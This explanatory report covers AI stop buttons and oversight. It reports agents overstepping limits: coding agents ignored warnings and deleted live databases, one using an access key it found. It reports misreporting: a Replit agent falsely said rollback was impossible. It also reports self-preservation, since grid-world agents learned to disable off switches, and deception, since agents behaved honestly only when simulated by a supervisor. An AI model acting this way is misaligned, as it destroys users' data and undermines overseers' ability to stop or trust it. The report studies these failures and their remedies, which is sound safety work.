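The best-known legal duty to provide a stop is in Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build this capability, and the organisation using the system must ensure that people oversee it. Article 26 also requires that organisation to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

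As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. An agent that merges ordinary customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not require the company in the example to have a stop.

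Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures and two Korean acts. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or withdrawing a customer's right to use the system. Such a measure could cut off one of an agent's connections but leave the agent running.

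None of the 40 documents specifies what a safe halt requires. The EU act doesn't establish who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when operation may resume, and it gives no public authority the power to press the stop button. The leading AI developers' safety policies commit them to delaying or withholding a model, but don't provide for halting one that is already running.

The United States has no federal law requiring AI systems to have a stop. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but as of early October, when Perez completed his survey, Congress had not enacted it. California's governor issued an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described the federal bills and the California order as proposals, some of which would let government officials order a shutdown.

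## Actions that cannot be undone

Stopping an agent limits what it does next, but the company still has to deal with what the agent has already done. Some actions are reversible, so someone can completely restore the earlier state. Others are repairable at a cost, such as a purchase that the shop will refund minus a fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, defines an action as irreversible if no repair exists or the repair would cost too much.

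According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), something can be restored exactly only if its earlier state was recorded in full, whoever wants to restore it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The same command can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on the circumstances. Deleting a customer's record is reversible only while a backup exists that the agent cannot reach. If the agent's password also gives access to the backup, one mistaken command can destroy both. Other actions depend on circumstances too:

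| Action | What makes repair possible | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A complete backup that the agent can't reach | The loss of anything written since the last backup |
| Payment | The recipient or the bank agrees to return the money | Fees, delays, and losses to a thief who has moved the money on |
| Message | It is still in a queue | What the recipient has read |
| Disclosure of a secret | The owner changes a leaked password before anyone uses it | A stranger's knowledge of a medical record or trade secret |
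| Physical act | Someone can move an undamaged object back | An injury or a fire |

Language models may already be taking physical actions. One of the riskiest groups of tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, though the company can't tell whether these calls were real or simulated.

Restoring a backup can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, putting back a saved copy of a whole file erased a colleague's later edit every time. Removing only the agent's change preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person. The company in the running example has a backup from six in the evening, so restoring all of it would erase any customer order placed at eight. Reversing the agent's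 merges one by one would avoid this, but only if the company has a log of what each merge changed.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in its study of agent autonomy appear to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call independently had that chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action in *n* calls would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ, or about 15% for 20 calls and 55% for 100. Most of these actions would do no harm. For example, the customer would usually want the email.

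Irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs, so real calls are not independent. A programming agent can edit files for hours without taking an irreversible action, while a customer-service agent may end every job by sending a message. Suppose nine agents in ten never act irreversibly, and 8% of the tenth agent's calls are irreversible. The average is still 0.8%, but the chance of an irreversible action within 100 calls is zero for nine agents and almost 100% for the tenth. If the database agent makes three calls to merge a pair and a fourth to send an email, 25% of its calls are irreversible, about 30 times the average.

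The average is a reasonable guide to Anthropic's traffic in early 2026, but a company can't use it to judge how dangerous its own agent is. Claude's labels apply to single calls, so they can miss harm that builds up over several, and they don't reliably separate real work from tests. Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, which gives more weight to agents that make many small edits, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

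Listing the tools its agent can use gives a company a better idea of which actions cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and labelled 115 of them (21%) irreversible in their broadest use. These labels are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help and agreed with the label for only 75. Most of his changes moved the tool to a less reversible class.

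### Coding agents that deleted live data

In three well-known cases, a coding agent deleted a database that people were using. First-hand accounts exist for all three:

| Case | What the agent deleted | How fast | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies | In seconds, according to the agent | The data, through the platform's rollback function |
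| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | A course platform with 2.5 years of student work, and its backups | With one command | The database, 24 hours later |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The main database and the backups its owner could see | In 9 seconds | The data, about three days later |

SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted its production database. SaaStr says the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The agent then told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he reported that the rollback had worked. People who lose data therefore have reason to check the recovery options themselves,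 whatever the agent tells them.

Alexey Grigorev, the owner of DataTalks.Club, successfully stopped an AI agent's work but lost his live database during the cleanup. He describes the incident, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services according to a file listing what already exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. Grigorev noticed and stopped it, then asked the agent to delete the duplicates. When he copied the old file across, the agent loaded it and ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted everything on the list, including the live database. He saw the agent announce the command and let it continue because the explanation sounded logical.

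Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Grigorev's account shows that the old file made the cleanup destructive. Amazon, his cloud provider, eventually found a backup that he couldn't see.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent that deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds had found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete databases. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

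Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, when the cloud provider, Railway, still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all of it, as Abdelwahab reports for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post of 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane says Railway's access keys could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious.

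All three owners feared for a time that the loss was permanent, and none had arranged the recovery beforehand. We can't estimate a recovery rate from three publicised cases, partly because a provider may try harder for a customer whose complaint is spreading online.

### Dry runs, backups and undo

A dry run lists what a command would do without running it. A dry run of Grigorev's final command would have listed the live database among the items to delete. But somebody has to read the list, and Grigorev had left that to the agent. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which is safer but loses much of the time the agent was saving. In the database job, the agent could spend the night listing the merges it would make. The work would then finish a day later, after the employee had checked the list.

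Backups protect against deletion if the agent's credentials can't access them and someone has tested that they work. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't control. Each night, software tests the latest backup by building a fresh database from it and running a simple query, which takes 20 to 30 minutes and adds to his storage bill. Replit now gives its agent a development database separate from the live one, so the agent's experiments don't change customers' data. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit saves connected databases along with the code.

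Researchers have proposed selective ways to undo an agent's work, many of them borrowed from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate agent can reverse them. POLAR itself looks for a way to undo each tool call before making it, and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one. Such methods are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

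*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a shadow copy of the files, and its emails and other outward actions wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the software checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the outbox or discards both. Like the monitor in *SafetyDrift*, this check can catch a leak that no single step reveals.

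In tests by Chen and colleagues, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect, while methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose the workflows and adapted the competing methods themselves, so the perfect score probably overstates how well Cordon would do elsewhere. Its main drawback is delay. If an agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue, the email can't stay in an outbox until the task is over. Cordon also can't recall an email after releasing it.

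Whether an agent's action can be undone depends partly on the service it uses. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each service publish an undo routine alongside every action, with a deadline for using it. Even then, some cloud services could reverse an action but not refund the payment, and some actions would still have no undo.

The idea of making AI systems avoid irreversible actions is older than language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to penalise reinforcement-learning systems for making states of the world unreachable. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained systems to recognise irreversible actions from the order in which events usually happen. A company that rents a finished model can't add a penalty to its training, so it has to rely on controls around the model.

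### Asking before irreversible steps

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic later reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure, but the testers described earlier also approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Asking users less often, and only about actions that matter, should help them pay attention.

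At Anthropic's average rate of irreversible calls, a program that asked for approval only before those calls would ask once in 125 calls, or about every ten minutes at the typical pace. For agents that mostly deal with customers, such a rule may produce no fewer prompts than asking before every change. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two agent benchmarks to see when different rules would have asked for approval. A rule that asked before every change produced 1,895 prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs. Their own rule, which asked about actions that were irreversible, hard to reverse or costly to repair, produced 1,904.

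Their rule did catch more attacks. In 29 runs, an attacker succeeded and the researchers could identify the responsible action. Their rule would have required confirmation before all 29 actions, and the simpler rule before 18. The difference came entirely from treating web requests as possible leaks.

Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of similar proposals, such as moving a file to the Trash or deleting it permanently. The models chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, although some pairs also differed in other ways. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to their choices, which is worrying for an agent that sends email. All the models stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out the tasks with tools than when they judged proposals,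 and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Automatic reviewers don't get tired, but they do miss things. Claude Code's reviewer makes a quick check first and then examines anything suspicious more carefully. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| Reviewer | Ordinary calls blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
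|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and careful review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the full reviewer's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

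The careful review makes sense for a programmer who would otherwise face constant interruptions. For irreversible actions, the quick check may be the better choice, especially if the program sets suspicious actions aside and carries on with other work. The quick check would flag about 85 of every 1,000 ordinary calls, compared with four for the careful review, but it would miss fewer dangerous ones.

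Cursor has a similar reviewer, which can also open files to see what a command would run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures show that the reviewer is convenient, but they don't establish that it is safe, because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

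### How long to hold an action

A hold period gives people time to catch what the reviewer missed. Suppose the agent asks to send its first wrong email at time zero, and the mail server holds every email for a period *H*. The email leaves at time *H* unless someone cancels it first. If the abort latency is *L*, the stop takes effect at time *L*, so it saves the first email only if

*H* > *L*

If the hold (*H*) is shorter than the latency (*L*), every email that the agent requests in the first *L* − *H* minutes is sent. The database agent requests an email every 20 seconds, which adds up to 30 emails during a ten-minute latency. A four-minute hold would let 18 of them go out, and a hold of more than ten minutes would stop them all.

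Holding emails before they are sent works only if stopping the agent also cancels the held emails and the agent can't release them itself. The hold must also cover every way the agent can take the action. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway held deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them on its website, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately, and the agent used that interface. Railway now holds both kinds of deletion.

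Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour hold would have given him plenty of time to cancel the deletion. The same hold would be too short for a company that lost a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Longer holds use more storage and keep data that a customer may have good reason to want deleted.

A hold also has to be long enough for slow responses, not just average ones. If the latency averages ten minutes and follows the exponential distribution used earlier, a ten-minute hold fails 37% of the time and a 30-minute hold fails 5%. Reducing the failure rate to 1% requires a 46-minute hold.

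In the overnight job, even a 46-minute hold on emails is too short if the alarm misses the mistake, as it would if the agent merged the records of a father and son who share a landline. The employee would then find the wrong merges at 7 a.m., six hours after the first one. An eight-hour hold would be long enough in that case, but not for a mistake at 10:05 p.m., because that email would go out at 6:05 a.m., before she woke up.

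A fixed release time is simpler. The mail server could hold all the emails until ten in the morning and send them only if the employee approves, so nothing goes out if she is ill. Few customers will mind learning at ten that the company has corrected their address. The same delay would be unacceptable for a fraud warning or a password reset, so those messages should not depend on an unattended overnight job.

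She would still have to find the bad emails among possibly hundreds. If she has to approve them one by one, she'll probably stop reading, as the testers did. The agent program could instead sort the merges by the evidence behind them, starting with pairs that have no date of birth or the placeholder date of 1 January 1900. She would then see the father and son among the first pairs.

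## Whether an agent learns from being interrupted

A kill switch, like a hold on outgoing email, works only if the agent doesn't find a way around it. An agent could learn to resist being stopped simply because its training favoured uninterrupted runs, even if it has no wish to survive.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in future. The resulting policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Interruptions can distort learning because they usually cut the reward short. Unless the algorithm treats interruptions separately, it attributes the lost reward to whatever the agent did beforehand.

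### How an agent can learn to disable its button

Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a job. In half of its jobs someone interrupts it, and it earns 0. Before starting, it can disable the stop button, which costs 0.1 in lost time. Its average reward is then:

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if it leaves the button alone
- 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it disables the button

An agent can learn to disable the button without knowing what the button is for. If it sometimes tries actions at random, it will eventually disable the button by accident. Those runs score better on average, so training makes them more common.

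An agent gains by disabling the button whenever the reward it gives up to do so is less than the chance of an interruption times the reward at stake. If each job is worth 1 and someone interrupts one job in 20, the expected loss is 0.05, so giving up 0.1 to avoid it leaves the agent worse off. If each job is worth 10, the expected loss is 0.5, and the agent gains by disabling the button. The incentive therefore grows with the value of the task and with how often people use the button, even when they use it conscientiously.

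An agent can also avoid interruptions without touching the button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owners care more about the boxes outside.

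A possible remedy, proposed by Armstrong in 2015, is to give the agent extra reward for each interruption to compensate for what it loses. In the button example, an extra reward of *x* raises the average for leaving the button alone to 0.5 + 0.5*x*, which exceeds 0.9 only if *x* is more than 0.8. If *x* is more than 1, the agent gets more reward from an interruption than from finishing, so it gains by provoking one. The extra reward therefore has to be close to the reward the agent would have got from the rest of the run, which nobody knows exactly in a real task.

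### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't teach it to avoid or seek being interrupted. To make this possible, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function *I* gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether to interrupt the agent, given everything that has happened. It might be 1 when an operator sends a stop signal and 0 otherwise.
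- The interruption policy *σ* is what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still.
- The sequence *θ*ₜ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect at step *t*.

If *π* is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* at step *t* is

*θ*ₜ*I* × *σ*(*a*) + (1 − *θ*ₜ*I*) × *π*(*a*)

The cap *θ*ₜ is the chance that a press of the button works, not how often people press it. This chance has to stay below one while the agent learns, because an agent that always halts in some situation would never find out what its other actions lead to there. It also has to rise towards one, so that in the long run the agent responds to every press.

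One schedule that satisfies the proof is *θ*ₜ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, with *c* above 0 and at most 1. If *c* = 1, about 7% of presses still fail after a million steps, which would be hard to accept in an emergency. But the scheme makes a fresh draw at each step, so an operator who holds the button down for three steps would fail to interrupt the agent only about 0.04% of the time. Setting *c* = 0.01 cuts the failure rate for a single press to about one in 1,400, but the agent learns much more slowly in the situations where people interrupt it.

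The formal definition compares the agent with an ideal one that follows the best policy for the task. Both start from a situation that the interrupted agent has reached, and nobody interrupts either of them after that. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some schedule of *θ*ₜ rising to one for which the difference between their expected future rewards shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time shrink to zero.

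In the button example, an agent that nobody interrupts earns 1 by leaving the button alone and 0.9 by disabling it. A safely interruptible agent therefore ends up leaving the button alone, even though people keep interrupting it.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each of which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target. If the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′, the targets are:

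- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) among all the actions available
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action the agent actually takes next

The discount *γ* gives later rewards less weight. The example below sets it to 1, so that all rewards count equally.

Suppose the job has two decisions. At the start, the agent either disables the button or leaves it alone. Halfway through, it either carries on and earns 1 or halts and earns 0. An interruption forces it to halt. Both algorithms learn that carrying on is worth 1 and halting is worth 0, but they use these values differently when they estimate the value of the first decision.

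| Algorithm | Value it gives the second decision | Leaving the button alone | Disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sarsa | The action taken, forced or not | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Safe Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 | 0.9 |

Sarsa counts the forced halts when it estimates the value of its actions, so it learns to disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong use a world with two situations to prove that Sarsa can't be relied on to ignore interruptions. In one situation, the agent can earn a reward of 0.9 at every step and nobody can interrupt it. In the other, it can earn 1 at every step, but interruptions force it to take an action that earns nothing. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, Sarsa chooses the situation with the 0.9 reward, however long it trains.

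The repair, which they call Safe Sarsa, is small. When someone interrupts the agent, the update ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the agent's own policy. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are both safely interruptible if the world has a finite number of situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and rewards are bounded. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, while the share of random actions gradually falls to zero.

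An on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns the value of the behaviour it is following, while an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn the value of one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't determine whether an algorithm is safe to interrupt, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions when it learns. Safety depends on whether forced actions enter the algorithm's estimate of future reward.

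### What the theorem leaves out

The result describes what the agent has learned after endless exploration. An agent working on a customer database would have to try every action in every situation repeatedly, including emailing the wrong people, so a company could let it learn this way only in a simulation. The table of values is also unrealistic for office work, where an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice.

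The theorem also doesn't cover how long it takes to stop an agent. A perfectly interruptible agent can send 30 wrong emails, or do serious harm, before anyone first presses the button. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has given the agent a correct reward function. If the reward is wrong, safe interruptibility has a drawback, because the agent doesn't learn from the interruption that it did anything wrong. If the employee stops the agent for merging a father's record with his son's and then restarts it, it will merge the next such pair unless she corrects the task or the reward.

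Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offer it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down, and it does show that intelligence alone doesn't produce resistance. But this agent plans as if it will always choose its own actions, because the worlds it considers don't include the interruptions. The proof doesn't cover an agent that knows the button can change what it will do later.

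They also acknowledge a gap in handling scheduled interruptions. A company that halts its agent at 2 a.m. every night wants the agent to save its work by then, but an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning algorithms on a simple off-switch problem. An agent moves across a grid towards a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The short route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. A longer route passes over a button that disables the interruption. The researchers trained each algorithm 20 times, for a million steps each time and from a different random starting point. They discarded the worst quarter of these training runs because training was unstable.

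A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. Langlois and Everitt later tried four more algorithms on the same off-switch problem:

| Algorithm | Tested by | Learned to disable the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Leike and colleagues | No |
| Q-learning | Langlois and Everitt | No |
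| Safe Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | No |
| Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | Yes |
| A2C | Leike and colleagues | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Langlois and Everitt | Yes |

Evolution strategies make random changes to a whole policy and keep those that raise the total reward, so anything that prevents interruptions counts as an improvement.

Rainbow passed only after Leike and colleagues changed their code slightly. When an interruption overrode the agent's move, the algorithm had to record the move that happened, not the one the agent had proposed. In the button example, if the algorithm records the proposed move, carrying on appears to earn nothing in half the runs. Its estimated value is then only 0.5, and Q-learning disables the button too. An engineer could easily make this mistake without noticing.

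Langlois and Everitt also found a drawback to ignoring interruptions. In another grid, the agent could drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its behaviour also ignores changes caused by damage, unless the designer records the two differently.

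Their third test gave the agent a reason to deceive its supervisor. The agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both, exploiting a flaw in the scoring brought more reward than doing the task honestly. Before a real task, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. Agents trained with Q-learning and Safe Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, and had their real tasks aborted. Agents trained with evolution strategies behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning and Safe Sarsa agents, even though they received less reward, because their misbehaviour made the faulty reward obvious.

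Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose a different remedy, in which the agent loses no reward when it is interrupted. Their simulated robot earns 10 points for each step in a work area and loses a point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes presses a stop button and moves the robot away by remote control. Under the proposed remedy, pressing the button also connects the learning program to a virtual copy of the world, where it keeps working and earning reward while the person moves the robot.

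When the person lets go of the button, a non-learning copy of the program steers the real robot back to work. The learning program stays in the virtual world until the robot is earning the full reward again. The table shows the reward in a 1,000-step run after 10,000 training runs.

| Condition | Total reward | Disabled the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
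| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtual world, gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Virtual world, immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The robot lost 22 points by disabling the button but avoided losing more than 4,000. With an immediate return, the robot still lost a little reward on the way back to work. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the work area, the version with an immediate return learned to disable the button every time, while the version with a gradual return still left it alone. Even a small loss can therefore be enough for an agent to learn to avoid interruption.

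The robot used Q-learning, so its behaviour with an ordinary button seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. The likely explanation is that the program recorded the remote control as an outside event rather than as its own actions. This is the recording problem that Leike and colleagues had to fix.

The virtual world would be hard to build for an office agent. An agent that emails a customer, for example, would need a simulated customer who replies convincingly. Riedl and Harrison also offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code. A coding agent with access to the machine that runs its agent program is close to being such an agent.

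### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn at once, each can learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because Adam doesn't dare to brake when it is very close. As a result, Adam is afraid to use his brake when he needs it on a snowy road, even though it still works.

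The original definition of safe interruptibility doesn't suit a setting with several agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep exploring every combination of situation and action, and that the way an agent updates its value estimates after a given action must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

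Agents that can see everyone's actions meet this standard if they use an algorithm such as Q-learning, because they can tell when another agent's action changed their reward. Agents that see only their own actions fail, even in a very simple game. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but picks at random in 20% of rounds, so choosing 0 earns the first agent a point 10% of the time. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, choosing 0 earns a point only 1% of the time. The first agent's estimate of the reward for choosing 0 then changes because someone interrupted the other agent.

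The researchers prove that a simple repair works, in which every agent receives a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted, and all of them discard the steps in which one was. Discarding these steps is safe because an interruption changes only which action an agent takes, not what follows from that action. Discarding data is risky in general. For example, if a designer removed every step that led to a certain situation, the agents would learn that they could never reach it.

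El Mhamdi and colleagues proved these results for agents that store their values in tables, and left neural networks to future work. The problem could arise with 20 agents sharing a database. If stopping one of them regularly reduces the others' reward, training could favour behaviour that keeps people from stopping that agent.

### Language-model agents and runs that end early

The agent probably learns nothing when the employee stops it at ten past one, because a rented model doesn't normally learn while it works. Riedl and Harrison's robot likewise left the button alone when the interruptions began only after training. The risk comes from the model's original training, or from later training on records of interrupted runs like hers.

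Developers often train language-model agents by reinforcement learning on whole runs. *TRACE* (2026) describes the typical method, in which a complete solution gets positive or negative feedback depending on whether the final answer is right, and the algorithm adjusts the policy directly. A2C, which learned to disable the off switch, also adjusts its policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues say they are not safely interruptible, but a simple change sometimes makes them so.

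Training runs do often end early, though usually because of a limit on length, not because a person steps in. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that every method has to specify how an unfinished run counts. Current practice varies:

- In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), an answer that hits the limit typically scores 0, even if it would have been correct.
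- *DAPO* (2025) penalises such answers by default, but found that leaving them out of the update made training more stable.
- *ScienceIDE* (2026) limits agents to 50 turns and leaves out the runs that hit the limit, but still counts their rewards in the average against which it judges the others.
- *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops some runs on purpose and gives them the reward that a model predicts they would have earned. This resembles Armstrong's compensation, and in the button example it would work if the prediction was between 0.8 and 1.

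The choice could decide whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions. Suppose the algorithm compares eight runs of the earlier job. Four disable the button and earn 0.9 each. Of the four that leave it alone, two finish and earn 1, and someone interrupts the other two. The algorithm makes each kind of run more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Adding up these differences gives the total push towards each choice:

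| Treatment of interrupted runs | Push towards leaving the button alone | Push towards disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| They score 0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Left out of the update, but counted in the average | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Left out completely | +0.13 | −0.13 |

Only the last treatment favours leaving the button alone. The middle one, which *ScienceIDE* uses for turn limits, would still favour disabling the button until the agent did so in about three runs out of four. This is a simplified calculation for runs of equal length, and the agents in *ScienceIDE* had no button to disable. If people interrupt mainly when the agent misbehaves, leaving interrupted runs out completely also removes the worst behaviour from the training data.

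Some evidence suggests that language models learn from cut-offs. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a model that lost reward for overlong answers wrote more concisely than one whose overlong answers were ignored, and it performed better in the final stage of training. Finishing sooner is a legitimate way to avoid a time limit, and usually what the developer wants. In office work, a harmful equivalent might be starting a background script early, because the script would finish the job even if someone halted the agent program. Training that rewarded the finished job would also reward this habit.

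No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this directly. Such a test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, randomly interrupt one copy but not the other, and compare how often each interferes with a stop. The theory and the grid-world experiments give good reason to expect a difference if interrupted runs score 0 and the agent can influence whether it is interrupted, but we can't infer from them how large the difference would be in a language model.

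Older evidence on training in general is suggestive but weak. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that questionnaire tests by Perez and colleagues in 2023 (a separate work from *The Law of Stop*) found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The evidence is weak because questionnaires record only stated preferences and don't test whether a model would interfere with a stop button.

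In the closest experiment, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a possible remedy, which was to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. The reward function gives an agent less each time it repeats a choice of run length, so the agent does best by varying the length at random while still working well within each run. Language models then took an unfamiliar test in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. According to the paper's summary, the training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

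After training, the models still chose to influence the shutdown about a quarter of the time or more, which is too often for anyone relying on being able to stop them. However, influencing it was their most likely choice on at most 1% of prompts, down from more than half before training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to shutdown resistance greatly reduce performance. Cullen and colleagues found no such reduction on their own tasks, where the language models were nearly as useful as possible, but they have not yet shown the same for agents that work for hours.

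## Whether an agent that plans ahead will accept a stop

The learning agents in the grid worlds began to avoid interruptions only after they had lost reward. An agent that plans ahead could interfere with the first stop it faces, because it can predict how the stop would affect its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes this worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers who study the problem usually say that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first, whether or not it has anything like a wish.

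### From having a goal to avoiding a stop

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal.
2. A stop would make the goal harder to reach.
3. The agent can affect whether the stop happens, and takes this into account when it plans.
4. Interfering costs the agent less than it gains.

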